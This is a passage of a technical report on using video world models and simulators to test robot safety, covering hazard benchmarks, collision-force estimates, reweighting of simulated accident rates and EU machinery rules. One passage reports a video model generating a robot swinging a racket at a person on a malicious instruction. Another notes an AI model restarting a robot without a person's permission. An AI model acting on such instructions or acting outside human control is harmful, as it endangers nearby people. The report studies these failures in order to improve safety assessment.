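Choromanski and colleagues checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials with real robots, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The basic comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions contained typos or were in another language. People watched each real or generated attempt and marked it a success or failure.

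The simulator ranked the eight versions well, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. To measure the ranking, Choromanski and colleagues looked at every pair of versions that the simulator put in the wrong order. The penalty for a wrong pair is the difference between their real success rates, so swapping two nearly equal versions costs little. With $R_i$ for the real success rate of version $i$ and $n$ for the number of versions, the overall score is

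$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j \text{ wrongly ordered with } i} |R_i - R_j|$$

A version that is in the right order with all the others adds zero, and a perfect ranking has a score of zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three versions succeed in 40%, 60% and 65% of real trials, and that the simulator predicts 20%, 45% and 40%. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, but their real success rates are only five points apart, so the score is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. That is nearly perfect, even though every prediction is at least 15 points too low. The real simulator's predictions were also lower than the real success rates. It can help a developer pick the better of two versions, but a safety assessor can't use it to determine how often either will succeed.

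The simulator also did fairly well with edited scenes. Choromanski and colleagues added coloured cloths, small and large soft toys, or unfamiliar objects for the robot to pick up, then built the same scenes with real props. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would affect performance least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. But if this figure comes from only the four kinds of change, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven.

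The videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training. Choromanski and colleagues found many failures of this kind, which would matter for safety if the familiar object were a knife.

### "Quick, grab the red block!"

For the safety test, Choromanski and colleagues generated pairs of pictures and requests that might lead the robot to do something dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again acting as the critic, kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard and the danger depended on both the picture and the request. In addition, either the request had to be ambiguous, for example about which of two bottles to pick up, or the workspace had to contain a person whom a wrong movement could injure.

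The Veo simulator tests excluded plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those before the robot moves. This makes sense because a simulator is most useful where the danger depends on how the robot carries out a harmless request.

In one scene, a person's hand is near a red block and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moves towards the block and touches the hand. In another scene, the robot closes a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt such scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

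This result goes further than the searches in physics simulators, because nobody reproduced those collisions in a real cell. A developer could find the problem with the red block on a computer and confirm it in an afternoon without endangering anyone.

But Choromanski and colleagues give no rate of unsafe behaviour. They show only examples, all from one version of the policy, so we can't tell how often the unsafe behaviour predicted by the simulator also occurs on the real robot. It is also unclear how many dangers the simulator misses. Finding out would require building props for scenes in which the simulated robot behaved well and testing the real robot in them. Even a rate would describe only the scenes that the generator and critic chose. The next section covers using real trials to correct a simulated rate.

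The video also can't show how hard the gripper pressed, though the tests with props could if a force sensor replaced the hand. A person who saw the gripper coming would probably pull away, or perhaps grab the block first. Any such reaction in the video is made up, and a prop doesn't react at all.

### Invented objects and missing harm

Choromanski and colleagues report that the simulator has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one example, a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one. Such errors can distort a safety test by showing the robot colliding with an object that shouldn't be there, or by letting a finger pass through the gripper when the two would really collide.

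The simulator's weakness with contact may also explain why its predicted success rates were too low, since the robot can't finish a task if the grip is rendered badly and the object slips out. The same weakness can make the robot look safer than it is. If the simulated gripper fails to pick up a knife, for example, it can't carry the knife towards somebody's hand.

Each simulated attempt lasts eight seconds, which is enough for one handover. It is too short to show a series in which only the third handover goes wrong, or a robot that drops something a minute after gripping it badly. Choromanski and colleagues consider consistent video of a minute or more an important goal for future work.

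They also want a VLM to replace the people who score the videos, which would make large tests much cheaper. This may work well for judging task success, but it seems premature for judging contact with a person, given how the VLMs did in TouchSafeBench. The VLM would also have to score videos that render contact badly.

A more basic problem is that video models are trained on few accidents of this kind. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the training data limit what such models can predict in rare or safety-critical situations. Recordings of robots at work presumably contain very few blows to people, so a model has to learn what one looks like from other videos. Google also filtered unsafe content out of Veo's original training data. Choromanski and colleagues don't define "unsafe" in detail, but if it included injuries, the model would have even fewer examples to learn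 from.

Some developers would like video models to avoid showing harm altogether. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) tests such models on 13 criteria, including whether they suppress harmful behaviour when given a malicious instruction. Kling 2.6 followed one such instruction and generated a video of a robot grasping a racket and swinging it at a person. Veo 3.1 Fast did better but still produced some unsafe videos.

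Refusing to generate violent scenes is reasonable for a public video generator but would be a serious fault in a simulator. If a policy's movements would bring the racket down on somebody's head, the video has to show this. A model that has learned to avoid violent scenes might instead show the arm stopping short, and the policy would pass the test. Developers who turn a public video generator into a safety simulator therefore need to check that it still shows harm when the robot's movements would cause it.

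### Learning to stop, or learning to spot an edited picture

In ROBOSHACKLES, Yin and colleagues also trained a policy called WoG on 6,000 of their generated hazardous clips and 6,000 real recordings of safe work. The policy learned to copy the robot's movements in the safe clips and to stay still in response to the hazardous ones.

WoG moved in 98.92% of the hazardous test scenes before training and 9.67% afterwards. Its success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1% on one set of simulated tasks and from 46.9% to 43.8% on another.

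The large improvement has two possible explanations. An image editor had altered every hazardous scene in both training and test, but none of the safe recordings, so WoG may have learned to stop either when a knife is near a hand or when a picture has traces of editing. The ordinary tasks can't distinguish between these explanations because their pictures come from a physics simulator, not the editor. A better check would be to make harmless edits to real scenes, such as replacing a mug with a sponge. If WoG also stopped in those scenes, it would be responding to the editing rather than to the hazard.

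Yin and colleagues list the mistakes their reviewers looked for in the videos: robot arms or objects floating without support, solid things passing through each other, and objects appearing from nowhere. These mistakes occurred in all six hazard categories. The clips that passed the review have almost perfect scores for physical plausibility, but these scores don't show how often the generator gets the physics right. Reviewers can also only remove mistakes they notice, so a subtle one, such as a knife falling slightly too slowly, would probably get through.

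The test counts any movement above a very small threshold as unsafe, so a robot that moved the knife away from the hand would fail. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples in which the robot resolves the danger. Standing still is often right, but a robot that has trapped someone's hand needs to let go.

### Hazard tests and guards in 2026

In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider ASIMOV-2.0's videos too general because they show hazards to people rather than dangerous actions by a robot. Their benchmark has 438 clips of household robots acting unsafely. Some come from Veo 3.1 and others from BEHAVIOR, a physics simulator in which people steered the robots into unsafe actions. Reviewers discarded generated clips that broke the laws of physics.

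Unlike Jindal and colleagues, Pu and colleagues had other annotators relabel a clip and settle on an answer when its first two annotators disagreed too much. They did this for 238 clips, more than half of the total. Removing those clips would have left a much smaller and easier test. Pu and colleagues also used a Gemini model to collect hazards but tested models from other developers, which avoids the overlap in ASIMOV-2.0.

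Each clip is labelled with four times: when the robot's movement first becomes dangerous, the deadline for intervening, the point of no return, and the impact. A warning gets full marks if it comes between the first two. The deadline is 0.2 seconds before the point of no return, which is too short for a robot that needs half a second to react and brake. All the clips are hazardous, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a perfect detection rate. The timing score would penalise alarms that come too early, but the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work.

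Another approach is to predict hazards while the robot works. *WAtcher* (November 2026) describes a guard that uses a model of the robot's actions and their consequences to stop dangerous movements. It tests the guard on a real UR7e arm in 60 layouts with a staged hazard, such as a bottle in the arm's path or a cup near the edge of the table, and in 60 similar layouts without one.

| Guard | Hazardous outcomes in 60 layouts | False alarms in 60 harmless layouts |
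|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – |
| Trained on simulation only | 25 | 7 |
| Trained on real data only | 23 | 12 |
| Without looking ahead | 13 | 4 |
| Complete | 6 | 3 |

This is better evidence than most of the studies above provide, because the hazards were physically present. It suggests that simulated and real data work much better together than either does alone. The benefit of looking ahead is less certain, since the difference between 13 and 6 could be due to chance. The robot finished its task in 44 of the hazardous layouts with the complete guard, compared with 18 without a guard, so the guard didn't achieve safety by keeping the robot from working. But the hazards were bottles and cups, so the experiment didn't test whether the guard can respond to a person who moves into the arm's path at the last moment.

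Google DeepMind continued its tests in July with ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 1,632 tasks, likewise distinguishes between situations that a robot can recover from by itself and those that need a person.

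Asking for help is sensible, but it can bring someone into the robot's workspace to fix a fault, and most of the deaths in Layne's count happened in that situation. A test of whether a robot asks for help should therefore also check that it stays still until the helper has left.

Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's newer robotics model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and automatically restarted it once the area was clear. Stopping is a clear improvement if it works reliably. Restarting without a person's permission is riskier, because the model may only have lost sight of somebody. The driverless forklift in the 2015 accident was also designed to restart automatically. The same model finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is acceptable for pouring coffee, but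 it is a large error for a moving robot arm.

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version in November and presented it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Nobody seems to have published a rate of unsafe contact with people for any of these models that was measured in a video simulator and then checked with real props. The Veo simulator and the tests with the red block already provide most of the method. Researchers would still need to choose the scenes in advance, count all of them, and build props for a random sample, including scenes in which the simulated robot did nothing wrong.

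## How synthetic hazards can mislead a safety assessment

A single simulated accident can be good evidence that a safeguard has a flaw. The risk of error grows when a safety assessment includes a number, such as a monitor's precision or a robot's collision rate, calculated from many such accidents. That number depends on which hazards the data include, how often they occur, how the simulated people behave, and how the software calculates force. Errors in these choices can make a robot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

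### 625 false alarms for each correct one

Suppose that a monitor recognises 80% of hazardous clips and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, also depends on how common hazardous clips are. With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $b$ of hazardous clips, the precision is

$$P = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In a balanced test, half of the clips are hazardous, so

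$$P = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.94$$

If only one clip in 10,000 is hazardous, the same monitor has a precision of

$$P = \frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0016$$

That is 0.16%, or about 625 false alarms for each correct one.

The invented cobot from the first section makes 400 handovers a shift and has a collision every 25 shifts, or once in 10,000 handovers. If each clip covers one handover, this monitor would raise about 20 false alarms a shift, or about 500 between collisions.

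How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the arm slows down for three seconds, 20 false alarms add up to a minute of slower work per shift, which seems acceptable in exchange for a warning before four out of five collisions. If the line stops until a supervisor checks it, workers will soon switch the monitor off.

An assessor should therefore ask for the recall and the false-alarm rate separately, and for the number of false alarms per shift. For half of its alarms to be right, this monitor could raise only one false alarm in 12,500 harmless handovers. By the rule of three, showing that its false-alarm rate is this low would take 37,500 harmless handovers without a false alarm, or about 94 shifts. Testing for false alarms doesn't need synthetic data, because ordinary work is easy to record.

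Benchmarks can hide a model's tendency to raise false alarms because they contain so many hazards. In TouchSafeBench's early-warning test, two thirds of the clips come just before a collision. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* also reports that the tested models raised a false alarm, on average, in 61% of risk-free clips that should have been easy. At one clip per handover, that would be 244 false alarms a shift.

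### From simulated collisions to an accident rate

A similar mistake can distort the robot's own collision rate. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 work cycles, makes the worker reach in too early in half of them, and gets 50 collisions, all in that half. The simulated collision rate is 5%, but it depends on how often the engineer chose to make the worker reach in early.

Suppose also that real workers reach in early once in 10,000 cycles, and that collisions happen only when they do. The engineer can correct the rate by giving each hazardous run a weight, which is the behaviour's real frequency $p$ divided by its simulated frequency $q$:

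$$w = \frac{p}{q} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002$$

$$\lambda = \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

The corrected rate is one collision in 100,000 cycles, 5,000 times lower than the simulated rate. A shorter calculation gives the same result. In the simulation, 50 of the 500 early reaches, or one in ten, ended in a collision. Early reaches happen in one of every 10,000 real cycles, so a collision happens in one of every 100,000.

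At 400 cycles a shift and 250 shifts a year, this means one collision a year. If workers actually reach in early once in 1,000 cycles, the rate is ten collisions a year, and if they do so once in 100,000 cycles, it is one every ten years. A tenfold error in the assumed frequency therefore produces a tenfold error in the estimated collision rate.

More simulation won't fix this. If 50 of 500 hazardous runs end in a collision, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%, which is already precise compared with a tenfold uncertainty. Observing real work would help more. An engineer who counts ten early reaches in 100,000 cycles can conclude that the true number is probably between 5 and 18 per 100,000. Watching ten times as many cycles would narrow the range to about 8 to 12.

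The assumption that collisions happen only after an early reach needs separate evidence. The simulator produced no collisions in 500 ordinary cycles, but by the rule of three this rules out only rates above 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000. Ordinary cycles could therefore cause far more collisions than early reaches do, and the simulation would probably not have shown any of them.

Statisticians call this kind of reweighting importance sampling. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) mention earlier work that used importance sampling to test self-driving software, and warn that the real distribution of situations is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees.

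### Hazards that nobody simulated

An engineer can extend the calculation to many behaviours by adding them up:

$$\lambda = \sum_k p_k\,c_k$$

Here $p_k$ is how often behaviour $k$ occurs and $c_k$ is the chance that it ends in a collision. A behaviour missing from the simulator adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

The clearest documented case in robotics is the simple workplace model that missed a fifth of the sequences that were dangerous in a detailed simulator. In their study of worker behaviour, Huck and colleagues consider missed hazards more worrying than false ones. They note that their own simulation can miss hazards because its worker can't stray from the walking path.

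Observing real work can show how large the gap is. Suppose an observer sees 300 departures from the planned routine in 100,000 cycles and sorts them into kinds, such as skipping a wait or reaching around the fence. If the simulated worker can reproduce only 240 of them, the simulator covers 80%. If just one of the other 60 would end in a collision, that would add one collision per 100,000 cycles and double the rate calculated above.

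The observer can also estimate how much is still unseen. By a rule known as the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next departure will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of departures so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. If six kinds occurred once among the 300 departures, about 2% of future departures will be of a kind that the observer hasn't seen. The estimate depends on how finely the observer sorts them, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new ones will be.

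Watching production would also miss most maintenance, and most of the deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance. Accident records are poor for estimating rates, but they help identify tasks to simulate. For hazards that remain unknown, an engineer has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on predicting what the worker will do, such as a low limit on speed and force.

### Simulated people who are too predictable

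A simulator can include the right behaviour but vary it too little. In the separation example from the first section, a robot moving at 1 metre a second needs 1.1 metres to stop in time for a worker who walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. If every simulated worker walks at exactly that speed, a gap of 1.1 metres passes every test. If a worker hurries at 2.5 metres a second, the robot needs 1.55 metres, so with a gap of 1.1 metres it would still be moving when they met.

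Simulated people can also make a robot look too dangerous. In the Habitat 3.0 tests, robots collided less with volunteers, who often stepped aside, than with simulated people controlled by unfamiliar programs. *HRIBench* simulates people who move in more varied ways, but it warns that they don't fully capture the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour, and that nobody should treat the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

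We found no documented case of a cobot that passed its tests because the simulated workers were too careful. The best example of this mechanism is a hypothetical one from driving. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) considers a self-driving car following a car with a simulated driver. If the simulated driver never reacts late or brakes too hard, following them is safer than following a real person, so a self-driving car designed with this model may not drive defensively enough. The argument applies equally well to a cobot whose simulated partner always lets go of a box on time.

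The same work suggests deciding which details a model needs by asking how far one could simplify an aspect of human behaviour before the outcome of the interaction changes significantly. For a handover, an engineer could vary the worker's reaction time but leave out blinking. Comparing the simulated reaction times with measured ones, especially the slowest few percent, would show whether the model is too regular.

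Engineers can also test a safeguard on people who break its assumptions. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) tests a self-driving car's safety monitor this way. The monitor computes which situations could lead to an unavoidable collision, adjusts its caution according to how well its model fits the other driver, and takes over from the car's planner when the danger is too close.

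The researchers tested it with three simulated drivers. One was rational, as assumed in the model, one was imperfectly rational, and one held the controls constant, as a distracted driver might. They measured excessive caution as well as safety, which matters because a car could avoid collisions just by never moving. The simulated distracted driver followed a simple script, whereas a real one might look up and swerve.

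### Forces that come out too low

A simulated collision force is only as accurate as the formula used to calculate it. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the specification's formula, which has the same form as the one Rustler and colleagues used. They used it to choose speeds at which four cobots should stay within the 280-newton limit for a blow to the hand, then drove each robot into a measuring device that imitated a trapped hand.

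A Techman TM5 moving at 0.28 metres a second hit the device 36 centimetres from the robot's base with a force of 427 newtons, about 50% over the limit. At 56 centimetres and the same speed, the force was 292 newtons. The formula predicts the same force at both distances because its estimate of the robot's mass ignores the arm's posture. The high force surprised Kirschner and colleagues, who had expected the formula to overestimate it because they had used the TM5's total mass, including parts that don't move.

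A more accurate estimate of a Franka arm's effective mass led to higher contact forces. The specification's simple rule gives a mass of 5.5 kilograms and allows a speed of 0.40 metres a second, which produced forces of up to 289 newtons. A full model of the arm's dynamics gives an effective mass of only 2.9 kilograms and allows 0.55 metres a second, which produced up to 413 newtons. The simple rule's overestimate of the mass had apparently compensated for something else the formula omits. Kirschner and colleagues think an accurate model would need to include how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking.

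Misclassifying the contact can cause an even larger error. If a robot hits a hand against a bench and pulls back at once, the hand can't recoil, but the contact is brief. A white paper by TÜV Austria, a testing company, and its partners treats contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards. Someone who follows this reading might enter 0.6 kilograms for the hand, as if it were free to move. The formula then gives the TM5 a speed limit of 1.25 metres a second instead of 0.28. Kirschner and colleagues didn't test that speed because they expected the force to exceed their device's 500-newton limit.

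Errors of this size would change the results of a hazard search. Under Huck and colleagues' threshold of 196 newtons for a blow to the back of the hand, a simulated blow of 190 newtons would pass. If the real force were 50% higher, it would be 285 newtons and exceed the limit itself.

Estimates can also be too high. Kirschner and colleagues report that the formula mostly overstated the force of blows to the back. Rustler and colleagues measured an average of 98 newtons in 60 impacts at 0.4 metres a second, while their two ways of estimating the force gave 175 and 210. Correcting for the foam on their measuring device raises the measured average only to about 122. An engineer therefore can't correct simulated forces by adding a fixed percentage to all of them.

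Measuring the force in the actual cell is more reliable. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports 2,250 measured collisions with two cobots and a traditional industrial robot. It calls on-site measurements "indispensable" because the effects of speed, direction, safety settings and padding depend on each other. It also improves the ISO formula by including the stiffness and thickness of the robot's soft covering, so measurements can make later simulations better.

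The drawback of measuring safe speeds is that it is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one position and one body part. For three positions and two body parts, this takes more than five hours, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the cell changes. They suggest measuring each robot model once, at many speeds and positions, and publishing the results as a map. An integrator could then start near the right speed and confirm it with only a few measurements.

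### When one generator makes both the lessons and the exam

Researchers normally test a detector on clips that it hasn't trained on. But if the same software generated the training and test clips, both sets share the software's flaws. For example, a detector can learn that simulated people have unusually sharp edges, which will improve its test results without helping it on real clips.

A system's accuracy on synthetic data can overstate its accuracy on real data. The accuracy of Mohammadi Amin and colleagues' lidar network fell from 98.9% in its own simulator to 45% on real scans. The size of this effect is unknown for generated hazard videos. Yin and colleagues trained a policy to stop in hazardous scenes, but it may have learned to recognise edited pictures instead of hazards, and nobody has tested it on scenes from a different editor.

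Badithela and colleagues ran one robot policy on the same kinds of task in two versions of a simulator that differed in lighting. Scores in the two versions had a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between the simulator and a real robot was 0.59. Agreement between two versions of one simulator is therefore weak evidence that either matches reality.

The overlap can also involve several models from one company. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google models selected the hazardous scenes, edited the pictures and generated the videos, and the policy under test was also Google's. Nobody has shown that this made the policy look safer, and real-world tests with props confirmed the examples the researchers tried. But if the models share a weakness, the selected scenes could fail to reveal it.

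Suppose the model that selects scenes fails to recognise 20% of hazards, and the policy mishandles 20%. If the failures are independent, the selected scenes will include about 80% of the hazards that the policy mishandles. If both models fail on the same hazards, the selected scenes will include none of them, and the policy will get a perfect score.

A developer can reduce this risk by testing on scenes from a generator that was not used in training, and by having people or another company's model select the scenes. If the detector's score dropped, it would have relied on the first generator's quirks. A stable score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because different generators are often trained on similar videos and may all render contact badly. Even a small set of real recordings is a better final test.

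### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. For the paired trials, they choose some real set-ups at random, build a simulated copy of each, and run the same policy in both. They then run many more trials in the simulator alone.

Let $Y_i$ be the real score in paired trial $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score. With $n$ paired trials and $N$ additional simulated ones, the simplest version of the estimate is

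$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second, the simulator's average error in the paired trials, corrects that average.

In one experiment, they trained a Franka arm to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. Each object got a score from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, averaged over five starting positions. For 60 objects, the average was 0.246 with the real robot and 0.188 in the simulator. Another 700 simulated objects had an average of 0.174. The corrected estimate is therefore

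$$0.174 + (0.246 - 0.188) = 0.232$$

The main benefit is a narrower margin of error. Adding the simulated trials to the 60 real results reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting an equally narrow interval without a simulator would have taken about 80 real objects, so the method saved about a quarter of the real work. The saving is modest, but the interval remains valid even if the simulator is poor, provided the simulated set-ups represent the real ones.

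That condition is hard to meet. Badithela and colleagues had only about 120 real objects, so most of the simulated ones came from a separate collection. In a second experiment, a general robot policy called $\pi_0$ put objects in a box. The average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects but 0.772 for the additional ones, which were perhaps harder to handle. The correction can't remove this difference, so it gives an estimate of 0.777, although the real robot's average was 0.825.

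The same calculation could help with the Veo simulator, whose predicted success rates were too low. The Veo researchers ran the same scenes with real robots, so they already have the paired results. Badithela and colleagues suggest studying how well paired results agree for video models of this kind.

### Why the correction weakens when collisions are rare

The paired trials are useful only if the simulator predicts which real trials will go well, meaning that the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores. In the tomato experiment, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences. In the first test of $\pi_0$, the variances were 0.138 and 0.090, and the method needed about 20% fewer real trials.

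When Badithela and colleagues left out the most difficult starting position, $\pi_0$ had an average real score of 0.983. It almost never failed, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. The differences between the two had twice the variance of the real scores, and adding simulated trials didn't narrow the interval.

Collisions with people should be far rarer than these failures. Suppose an engineer runs 60 paired trials of ordinary work and the real robot hits nothing. If the simulator shows a collision in three of them, the correction subtracts 5 percentage points from the simulated rate. This may bring the estimate close to zero, but 60 trials without a collision are too few to tell whether the real rate is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

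A simulator that showed no collisions in the 60 trials could still be missing a kind of collision that happens only occasionally. By the rule of three, showing that it misses a collision in fewer than one in 100,000 cycles would take 300,000 paired trials without a missed collision. A team that could run that many real trials would have little need for the simulator.

The engineer can get much more from 60 trials by using them on the hazardous behaviour. In the earlier example, 10% of simulated early reaches ended in a collision. The engineer could pick 60 of those runs at random and repeat them with the real robot and a dummy arm. Suppose that the simulator shows a collision in six of them and the real robot hits the dummy in 12. The corrected chance of a collision is then

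$$0.10 + \frac{12 - 6}{60} = 0.20$$

Multiplying the 20% by the frequency of early reaches, one in 10,000, gives two collisions in 100,000 cycles instead of one. The margin of error on the 20% would be about 10 percentage points, which is much better than a tenfold uncertainty. The paired trials can't correct an error in the frequency of early reaches.

Such trials are practical. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* reports tests of 72 combinations of settings, directions and places on the robot, each run ten times in a simulator (720 runs) and three times with a real arm and an obstacle (216 runs). However, a dummy doesn't flinch or pull away, so the correction applies to the robot and its sensors more than to the person.

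Recording the force or the smallest distance in each run, instead of only whether there was a collision, would also help. In two runs without contact, the robot may have missed the person by 2 centimetres and by 50, and a simulator that predicts these distances well deserves more trust than one that correctly predicts only whether there is a collision.

### What the standards and the law require

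Standards and laws so far give assessors little specific guidance on synthetic evidence. According to Kirschner and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 allows an integrator to estimate contact forces by experiment or simulation. It provides a formula for transient contact but none for quasi-static contact, such as a trapped hand, so the integrator must measure the force in those cases.

Most of that specification is now in ISO 10218-2:2025. We found no account of the 2025 editions having a rule that accepts or excludes synthetic data. An integrator who relies on simulated forces would therefore have to justify them. The TM5 results show why a formula from the specification isn't enough by itself.

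In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The regulation covers machines whether or not they contain AI. The AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from that part of the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The article on machinery, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, doesn't mention simulation or synthetic data.

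The requirements to be carried over include data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to a UK government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could affect people's health and safety. If the Commission keeps this duty, it could matter considerably for synthetic hazards, because a set of generated workers who are all upright adults of average height is biased in this way.

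Until then, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A machine that complies with them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

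People disagree about how serious this gap is. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the European Trade Union Confederation's view that the Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent rules for AI, and that a standard can't create a protection missing from the law. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply and that the stated aim is to reorganise the AI rules, not to abolish them. It agrees that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

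Under the Omnibus's definition of a safety component, AI performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience, automation or better performance. A monitor clearly qualifies if it stops the robot arm when someone reaches in. It is less clear whether a policy that moves the arm qualifies, since its purpose is to do the work. The UK memorandum also includes AI that could create a safety risk if it fails, which would seem to cover such a policy.

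A company that sells a cobot with an AI monitor in 2027 will therefore have to show that the machine is safe, probably without detailed rules on how much of the evidence may be synthetic. The company would be wise to record which generator produced the data, which clips were discarded, where each assumed frequency came from, and how the simulated results compared with real trials. Whatever the Commission decides, an assessor needs this information to check for the errors described above.
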